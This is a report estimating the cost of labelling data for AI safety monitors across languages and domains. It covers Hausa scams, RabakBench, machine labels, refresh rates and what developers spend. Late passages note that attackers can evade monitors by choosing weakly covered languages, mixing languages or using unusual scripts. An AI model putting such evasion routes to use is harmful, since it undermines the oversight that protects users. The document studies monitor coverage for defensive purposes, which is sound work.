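In Hakimi and colleagues' German study, a human label cost roughly 65 times as much as one from GPT-5.2. At that ratio, the machine equivalent of a $0.17 human judgement would cost about a quarter of a cent. Even so, to save money, Azime and colleagues tried only one version of their instructions on each paid model, compared with five on each open model. GPT-4o was also fast, labelling the 1,095 dialogues of Ajayi and colleagues in 14 minutes, while the volunteers received theirs in batches over 11 days.

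The cheapest way to find real scams may be to have people check only the messages that a model flags, as in the earlier example of a probe labelling Hausa messages. With prevalence π, a model with recall r, a machine price m and a human price c per checked message, the cost is

cost of one confirmed scam = m / (rπ) + c / precision.

At a prevalence of 0.16%, a machine labeller with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate has a precision of about 13%. Finding one scam then costs about $1.80 in machine labels and about $4 in human checks, compared with $310 by random sampling. Examples found this way are suitable for training but not for measuring recall.

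This saving depends on how well the model labels Hausa. RabakBench offers some evidence from Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore that borrows from Malay, Hokkien and Tamil. Six fluent speakers labelled 50 examples. Chua and colleagues then tested six language models by leaving out one person at a time and comparing how well the model and that person agreed with the other five. The three best models each had a kappa of 0.68 to 0.72 against the speakers' consensus, although these scores may be slightly too high if the team used the same 50 examples to choose the models. Those three models then labelled all 1,341 Singlish examples by majority vote. The method needed 300 human judgements instead of about 4,000.

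With so few human labels, a mistake in the instructions can spread through the whole dataset. Chua and colleagues criticise guard models for treating a threat to "jump down MRT track" (Singapore's rail system) as a self-harm risk, when local people use the phrase to express frustration. But their own instructions to the labelling models give a sentence with the same phrase as an example of suicidal thoughts. All three models would have followed that instruction, so a majority vote could not correct it.

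The team then machine-translated the examples into Chinese, Malay and Tamil and copied the labels. To guide the translation, speakers of each language took three rounds to choose or write 20 sample translations. In Malay, only two of the final 20 came from a language model, mostly because annotators preferred colloquial spellings. Native speakers later rated the machine translations on a scale from 1 to 5. Malay scored 4.1, the same as the human translations, but Tamil scored 2.5 against 3.3 for human translations, so some copied Tamil labels may no longer fit the text.

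The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model had an F1 of 87% in Chinese and 77% in Tamil when given RabakBench's categories as its policy. A model that flagged every example would get 87%, because 77% of the examples are unsafe. On the dialogues of Ajayi and colleagues, GPT-4o's labels agreed more with the original Western labels (macro F1 of 0.71) than with the Nigerian (0.67) or Indian (0.60) ones. Both tests used older or smaller models, and current ones may do better. Before relying on a model's Hausa labels, the company should have several speakers label a small set, which was RabakBench's first step.

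### Labels go out of date

Every post in the Myanmar project contained at least one listed hate term, but just under 4% of the posts were hateful. The list included 72 terms from an international database, left after annotators removed those with too many harmless uses, and 88 that a local technology organisation had collected while tracking hate speech about Covid-19. Only two terms appeared in both sources. This small overlap does not prove that the language had changed, because neither source was complete. But Nkemelu and colleagues also saw new hate terms emerge quickly as public attention moved to new events. Their classifier missed hateful posts without the familiar terms and flagged harmless posts that contained them.

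The old labels remain correct for the old posts, but they cover less and less of what people write. The same is true of test labels. If Hausa scammers adopt a new code word for an advance fee, a monitor can keep its score on last year's test set while missing this year's scams. A change of policy, by contrast, can make the old labels wrong.

The company therefore has to pay for labels repeatedly. Labelling 500 new messages every three months would cost $1,000 a year at $0.50 each, if the company keeps its Hausa annotators available. If it dismisses them between rounds, it may have to pay much of the $3,000 fixed cost again each time. The three-month interval is a guess, because Nkemelu and colleagues did not measure how quickly labels lose their value. The company can adjust the interval by testing the monitor on each new batch before training on it, and should label more often if recall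 on user-reported scams keeps falling from batch to batch.

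## An estimate of label costs as deployment spreads

New labels for the Hausa monitor cost the company about $1,000 a year. The developer of a widely used model needs similar labels for many more contexts, and new contexts appear whenever people in another country or occupation start using the model. A rough estimate of the total cost depends on how many contexts need labels, how many labels each one needs, what a label costs and how often the developer has to label again.

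### How widely people use the models

More than half of ChatGPT users now write mainly in a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). The most common of these languages are Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. Among languages with at least a million active users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have increased their share of users fastest since July 2023. The number of weekly users has grown fastest in Africa and Asia, though these are growth rates, not user numbers.

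Anthropic reports that India accounted for 5.8% of the use of its chatbot, Claude.ai, in November 2025, second only to the United States. An earlier Anthropic report compares each country's use of Claude with the size of its working-age population. Use was 4.6 times the expected level in Singapore but only a fifth of the expected level in Nigeria, so traffic in Hausa, a major Nigerian language, is probably small today.

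The models' uses are as varied as their languages. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) sorts Claude conversations by what Claude produced into more than 30 categories, from recipes to database queries. It also surveyed users in the 22 major groups of the US occupational classification. Computer and mathematical work makes up roughly 30% of use. OpenAI sorts messages into 53 categories and finds that, six months after signing up, people have tried twice as many kinds of task as they had in their first month. The number of contexts can therefore grow even without new users.

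A few tasks account for a large share of traffic, but that share may be shrinking. The ten most common tasks made up 19% of Claude.ai traffic in February 2026, down from 24% three months earlier, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. Two samples are weak evidence of a trend, and the February sample covered only one week. Traffic from software that calls the model directly is more concentrated, and iAfrica reports that the top ten tasks made up almost a third of it in November 2025. A developer who labelled data for only the ten most common tasks in each channel would still miss most of the traffic.

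The estimate below assumes 100 languages and 20 domains. Twenty is close to the number of occupational groups. A hundred is a small fraction of the roughly 7,000 spoken languages, and Anthropic tells customers that Claude can handle "most world languages". The estimate ignores differences between types of task. If each language-domain pair had five types of task that needed separate labels, every figure for separately labelled pairs would be five times as large.

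### Which languages developers test for safety

Developers test safety in far fewer languages than their models can handle. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports pre-release tests across 16 policy areas, with requests in seven languages (English, French, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Mandarin Chinese and Korean). The list omits Spanish and Portuguese, the two most used languages on ChatGPT after English, and all languages from sub-Saharan Africa.

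Seven languages and 16 policy areas make 112 combinations, but the main results pool all seven languages. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions a product adds to every conversation), Claude Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.67% of harmful requests. If a language made up a seventh of the test and scored 10 points below the others, it would lower the overall figure by only about 1.4 points.

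Anthropic also ran these tests without the probes and other monitoring that it uses in its products, so they measure only the model. The published results would be the same whether a developer's monitor worked in 50 languages or only one.

OpenAI's documents provide even less information about languages. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests based on difficult conversations from real use, without naming their languages, and reports results by type of harm. Because the conversations come from real use, they may well include many languages, but probably few examples of any rare one.

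Outside evaluators have gone somewhat further. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) tested models in 18 languages. That is typical of public tests, most of which cover 10 to 20, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The Forum says nobody yet knows whether weaker safety outside English comes from the models, the classifiers around them or both. It recommends testing the two separately and reporting results by language instead of as a single score.

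Developers already have the raw conversations they need to test more languages. hilaryan's *One Model, Many Personalities* describes a study of the values Claude expresses, for which Anthropic sampled 309,815 conversations in the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai. That is about 5,000 conversations per language for each of three models, which is more than the number of labels per context in the basic estimate. The February 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was Anthropic's first to compare accuracy in English with accuracy in several low-resource languages. However, that comparison covers only whether the model answers correctly, which it can do in Hausa even if its monitor misses scams written in Hausa.

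### The basic estimate

The yearly cost of labels is

cost = contexts × labels per context × price per label × rounds per year.

Suppose each context needs 2,700 labels, as in the Spanish hate-speech experiment, with 200 for training and 2,500 for tuning and testing. If three people each spend 30 seconds judging a message and earn $20 an hour, a label costs $0.50. The table shows the cost of one round of labelling.

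| What the developer labels | Contexts | Labels per context | Price per label | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short texts, with languages and domains covered separately | 120 | 2,700 | $0.50 | $162,000 |
| Short texts, for every pair of language and domain | 2,000 | 2,700 | $0.50 | $2.7 million |
| Agent transcripts, for every pair | 2,000 | 2,700 | $50 | $270 million |
| Short texts, to measure recall in every pair on random traffic | 2,000 | 154,000 | $0.50 | $154 million |

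The lowest cost estimate assumes that labels carry over freely between languages and domains. The developer labels one mixed set of messages in each of 100 languages and one set for each of 20 domains, perhaps in English. The developer then relies on the monitor to combine what it has learned, for example by recognising a Hausa loan scam after training on Hausa chats and English loan advice.

At the $3,000 per context assumed for Hausa, recruitment, guidelines and training add $360,000 to the first round for 120 contexts, more than twice the price of the labels. Covering every pair would add $6 million if each pair needed its own guidelines and training, but much less if one Hausa team could label all 20 domains.

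The cost difference between the first two cases grows as deployment spreads. Adding a language costs $1,350 if labels carry over freely, but $27,000 if every language-domain pair needs its own labels, because the developer has to label 20 domains in the new language. In the second case, adding a domain costs $135,000 because the developer has to label it in 100 languages. If the numbers of languages and domains both double, the total cost doubles in the first case and quadruples to $10.8 million in the second.

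Agent transcripts cost so much here because of the assumed price of $50 each. That would pay for 20 minutes of a specialist's time at $150 an hour, or 50 minutes each from three people at $20 an hour. The real price depends on the transcript's length and difficulty. At the $1.33 calculated earlier for one annotator to label an eight-step transcript, labelling every pair would cost about $7 million instead of $270 million.

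The most demanding case for short texts is using random messages to measure the recall of each pair's monitor to within 5 percentage points when prevalence is 0.16%. The 200 training labels per pair are too few to affect the total number of labels in that case.

The table also leaves out images and speech, which take different amounts of time to judge. According to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*, people in Latin American countries use multimedia messages more than average, so testing a monitor only on Spanish text would leave out part of what they send. The Frontier Model Forum recommends including such material in multilingual tests.

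### Too few people and too few messages

Labour may be a bigger obstacle than money to measuring recall in every language-domain pair. With 20 domains, the developer needs 3.08 million labelled messages in each language. Three 30-second judgements per message would take about 77,000 hours, or 43 years of full-time work for one person at 1,800 hours a year.

A developer could hire 43 Spanish or Hindi speakers for a year without much difficulty. For a language with few speakers, or few who have a computer and the time, it may find nobody to hire at a reasonable price. *AfriHate* reports that the two large marketplaces it tried had no annotators for African languages. Three people labelled the Hausa prompts in *AfriGuard*, and a team of that size would need 14 years to do the same work as the 43.

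Labelling 2,700 short texts in each of 20 domains takes 1,350 hours per language, or about 11 weeks for a team of three. If the developer labels only one mixed set of 2,700 texts per language, the work takes less than 70 hours. Labelling the same number of agent transcripts as in the 20-domain case, at 20 minutes each, would take 18,000 hours per language, or ten years for one specialist fluent in that language.

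Specialists who know the language are even harder to find than ordinary annotators. The Frontier Model Forum says that tests for weapons and cyberattacks need people with both native fluency and deep technical knowledge. Export controls can restrict who may see the material, and every additional translator or annotation platform makes a leak more likely, so a developer may be unable to use the specialists it finds.

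Suppose four of the 20 domains, such as medicine and cybersecurity, need specialists at $37.50 per label, the price calculated earlier for difficult cases. Labelling every pair would then cost about $43 million instead of $2.7 million, and the four specialist domains would account for 95% of the total. The need for specialist labels may grow, because health-related documentation was among the fastest-growing workplace uses of ChatGPT in early 2026, according to OpenAI.

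Rare contexts may also have too few messages to label. If users send 100 messages a day in one language and domain, collecting 154,000 takes more than four years, even if the developer labels every message. By then the developer will have replaced the monitored model several times. Spending more can't speed this up, so the developer can't measure its monitor's recall that precisely in such a context. It has to rely on data from other languages and domains, or on written test cases.

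### Varying transfer, refresh rate and selection

Experiments on transfer suggest that the developer would need to label between 120 and 2,000 contexts. The probes for high-stakes situations transferred well between kinds of conversation, but those for instruction following hardly did. If the developer covers languages and domains separately, and a tenth of the 2,000 pairs also need their own labels, it has 320 contexts to label. The table shows the yearly cost in millions of dollars for one and for five rounds of labelling a year.

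| | 120 contexts | 320 contexts | 2,000 contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short texts, one round | 0.16 | 0.43 | 2.7 |
| Short texts, five rounds | 0.81 | 2.2 | 13.5 |
| Recall on random traffic, one round | 9.2 | 25 | 154 |
| Recall on random traffic, five rounds | 46 | 123 | 770 |
| Agent transcripts, one round | 16 | 43 | 270 |
| Agent transcripts, five rounds | 81 | 216 | 1,350 |

To save money this way, the developer needs test labels in every pair to find out which ones need their own labels. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that detecting a pair in which the monitor misses 20% of harmful messages instead of the usual 10% takes about 200 harmful examples. If the developer selects likely cases and a quarter of them are harmful, finding 200 harmful examples costs $400. Checking all 2,000 pairs would cost $800,000, about five times as much as the labels for the 120 separate contexts. The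 check would reveal large failures on known kinds of harm, but not harms that the selection method overlooks.

Five rounds a year roughly matches how often developers release models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 is dated June 30. Claude Fable 5.1 followed nine weeks later, on September 1, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) came ten weeks after that. Sonnet and Fable are separate product lines, so not every release replaces the one before it.

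Labels on users' requests stay valid for a new model, but the developer has to replace labels on the model's replies or actions, as with probes after an update. Five full rounds of labelling a year is therefore a realistic assumption for agent transcripts but too many for short requests. If the developer instead labels 500 new requests per pair every three months, as the company does in Hausa, covering all 2,000 pairs costs $2 million a year.

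The time of year when data is sampled also matters. Anthropic found that conversations about tax were eight times as common on Claude on April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, as on an average day in May. A developer who labels a random sample in May will have few examples of the tax questions, and perhaps the tax scams, that arrive in April. Spreading the labelling over the year avoids this at no extra cost per label.

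Selecting messages reduces the cost of measuring recall, but it would still be expensive. In the favourable example of sampling by monitor score, the number of labels per pair fell from 154,000 to about 61,000, which would cut the total cost from $154 million to $61 million. With random sampling, accepting a margin of 10 points instead of 5 would cut the total to $39 million. Measuring recall once per language, over all domains together, instead of separately for every pair would save the most. It would cost $7.7 million for 100 languages with random sampling. The developer would then know how well the monitor works in Hausa on average, but could miss a complete failure on loan advice if loan advice is a small part of Hausa traffic.

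Machine labels could make every case cheaper, but the developer has to check them in each language. In a joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, testers translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages and compared language models' judgements with those of human experts. The Frontier Model Forum reports that the largest gaps between the two were in Japanese and Telugu. Japanese has plenty of digital text, so a developer can't assume machine labels are reliable in every well-resourced language.

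### Whether rare contexts are worth the money

A developer could argue that rare contexts matter little because few people use them. Suppose a service handles 50 million English messages and 100,000 Hausa messages a day, and 0.16% of each are harmful. English then has 80,000 harmful messages a day and Hausa has 160. Raising recall by one percentage point in English would catch 800 more harmful messages a day, while raising it from 20% to 80% in Hausa would catch 96 more.

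But the English improvement may cost far more. If the English monitor already has 100,000 labels and needs another 100,000 to gain that one point, the improvement costs $50,000, or $1,000 for every 16 additional harmful messages caught per day. The Hausa labels cost $4,350 including recruitment and training, or $1,000 for every 22 additional harmful messages caught per day. On these assumptions, labels in a new language catch more harmful messages per dollar if the language has more than about 73,000 messages a day. Once the developer has a trained team, that threshold falls to about 23,000.

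The argument from low traffic is therefore reasonable for the smallest languages but weak for medium-sized ones. These figures depend heavily on how much the labels improve recall. If translated English examples already give the Hausa monitor 70% recall, paying for 2,700 new labels to reach 80% is much less worthwhile.

Harm per message could also be greater in rare contexts. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a country with weak controls on biological materials, where an answer that would be low-risk elsewhere could give an attacker real help. The prevalence of harm also differs between places, but *HATEDAY* found a lower rate of hate in Kenya than in India, which does not suggest that harm is more prevalent in less common contexts. Determining whether a context has more harm than average requires test labels from that context.

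A stronger reply is that people who want to misuse a model can choose their language. Suppose a monitor's recall is 90% in every language except one, which has 20% recall and 0.1% of the traffic. Average recall over all traffic is still 89.9%. But an attacker who discovers the weak language will get past the monitor 80% of the time instead of 10%, and can use machine translation if they don't speak it. Some Quechua speakers have already used their language in this way on social media.

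This reply applies best to harms that don't depend on the language of the request. Someone who gets a working cyberattack from a request in Hausa can use it anywhere, but a phishing letter in Hausa threatens mainly people who read Hausa, although the sender could translate it. The developer can also translate messages into English and run its English monitor on them, which needs computing power but few labels. Attackers may still get through by mixing languages or writing in an unusual script, which the Forum lists among known methods for evading safeguards.

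The Forum proposes dividing languages into tiers, with full tests for the most important languages, basic tests for others and a minimum standard for the rest. It recommends covering more languages for adversarial attacks, because attackers can use any of them. It gives no numbers or prices. A developer might label all 20 domains in 20 languages, one mixed set in each of 30 more, and 200 harmful examples in each of the remaining 50. At the prices above, these tiers would cost $540,000, $40,500 and $20,000 respectively, or about $600,000 in total. The minimum standard accounts for only about 3% of that total, so low traffic is a poor reason to skip testing a language altogether, though it may justify skipping the full tests.

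### Comparing the totals with what developers spend

The feature *Feeding the machine* reports that no good statistics exist on how much AI labs spend on data made by experts. Rough estimates it gathered from investors and industry insiders put the total at over $10 billion a year, most of it from about five companies. One reason for the lack of statistics may be the way labs buy data. The Information reports that individual teams or researchers at some labs sign their own contracts with suppliers, while OpenAI has a central data team.

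Figures for single companies are smaller. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* mentions a forecast of $500 million for training data in one year. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's total expenses in 2025 at $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models and $2.7 billion for running them, which leaves about $2.9 billion for staff, data and everything else. None of these figures separates safety labels from other data. Anthropic states in its system card that it uses crowd workers for safety evaluation and adversarial testing, but not how much it pays them in total.

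Labelling short texts once for every pair would cost $2.7 million, about 0.5% of the $500 million forecast. Labelling agent transcripts for every pair would cost $270 million, more than half of the forecast. Measuring recall on random traffic for every pair would cost almost a third of it. Five rounds of labelling agent transcripts would cost $1.35 billion, nearly half of what Anthropic had left in 2025 after paying for computing.

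These amounts look small next to OpenAI's computing bill. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI's president testified the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* puts the part for training models at $32 billion. One round of agent transcripts for every pair would cost about 0.5% of the $50 billion. OpenAI already pays for large-scale monitoring. It monitors all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost".

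A large developer can therefore afford most of the scenarios, but a small company can't, and the Hausa chat company would struggle to afford several of them. Even the largest developers can't afford to measure the recall of agent monitors in every pair from random traffic. If each transcript costs $50 to label and 0.16% of transcripts contain something harmful, one round costs $15.4 billion. That is more than the low end of the rough estimate of all labs' combined yearly spending on expert data.

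For short texts, the estimated cost depends most on how precisely the developer wants to know its monitor's recall in each pair. Measuring recall on random traffic instead of using 2,700 labels raises the cost by a factor of 57. Whether labels carry over between languages and domains changes the cost by a factor of 17, and the refresh rate changes it by at most a factor of five in these scenarios. For agents, the price of labelling a transcript matters just as much, and the $50 used here is a guess. A developer could replace that guess by timing a few specialists as they label a hundred transcripts from its own agents.
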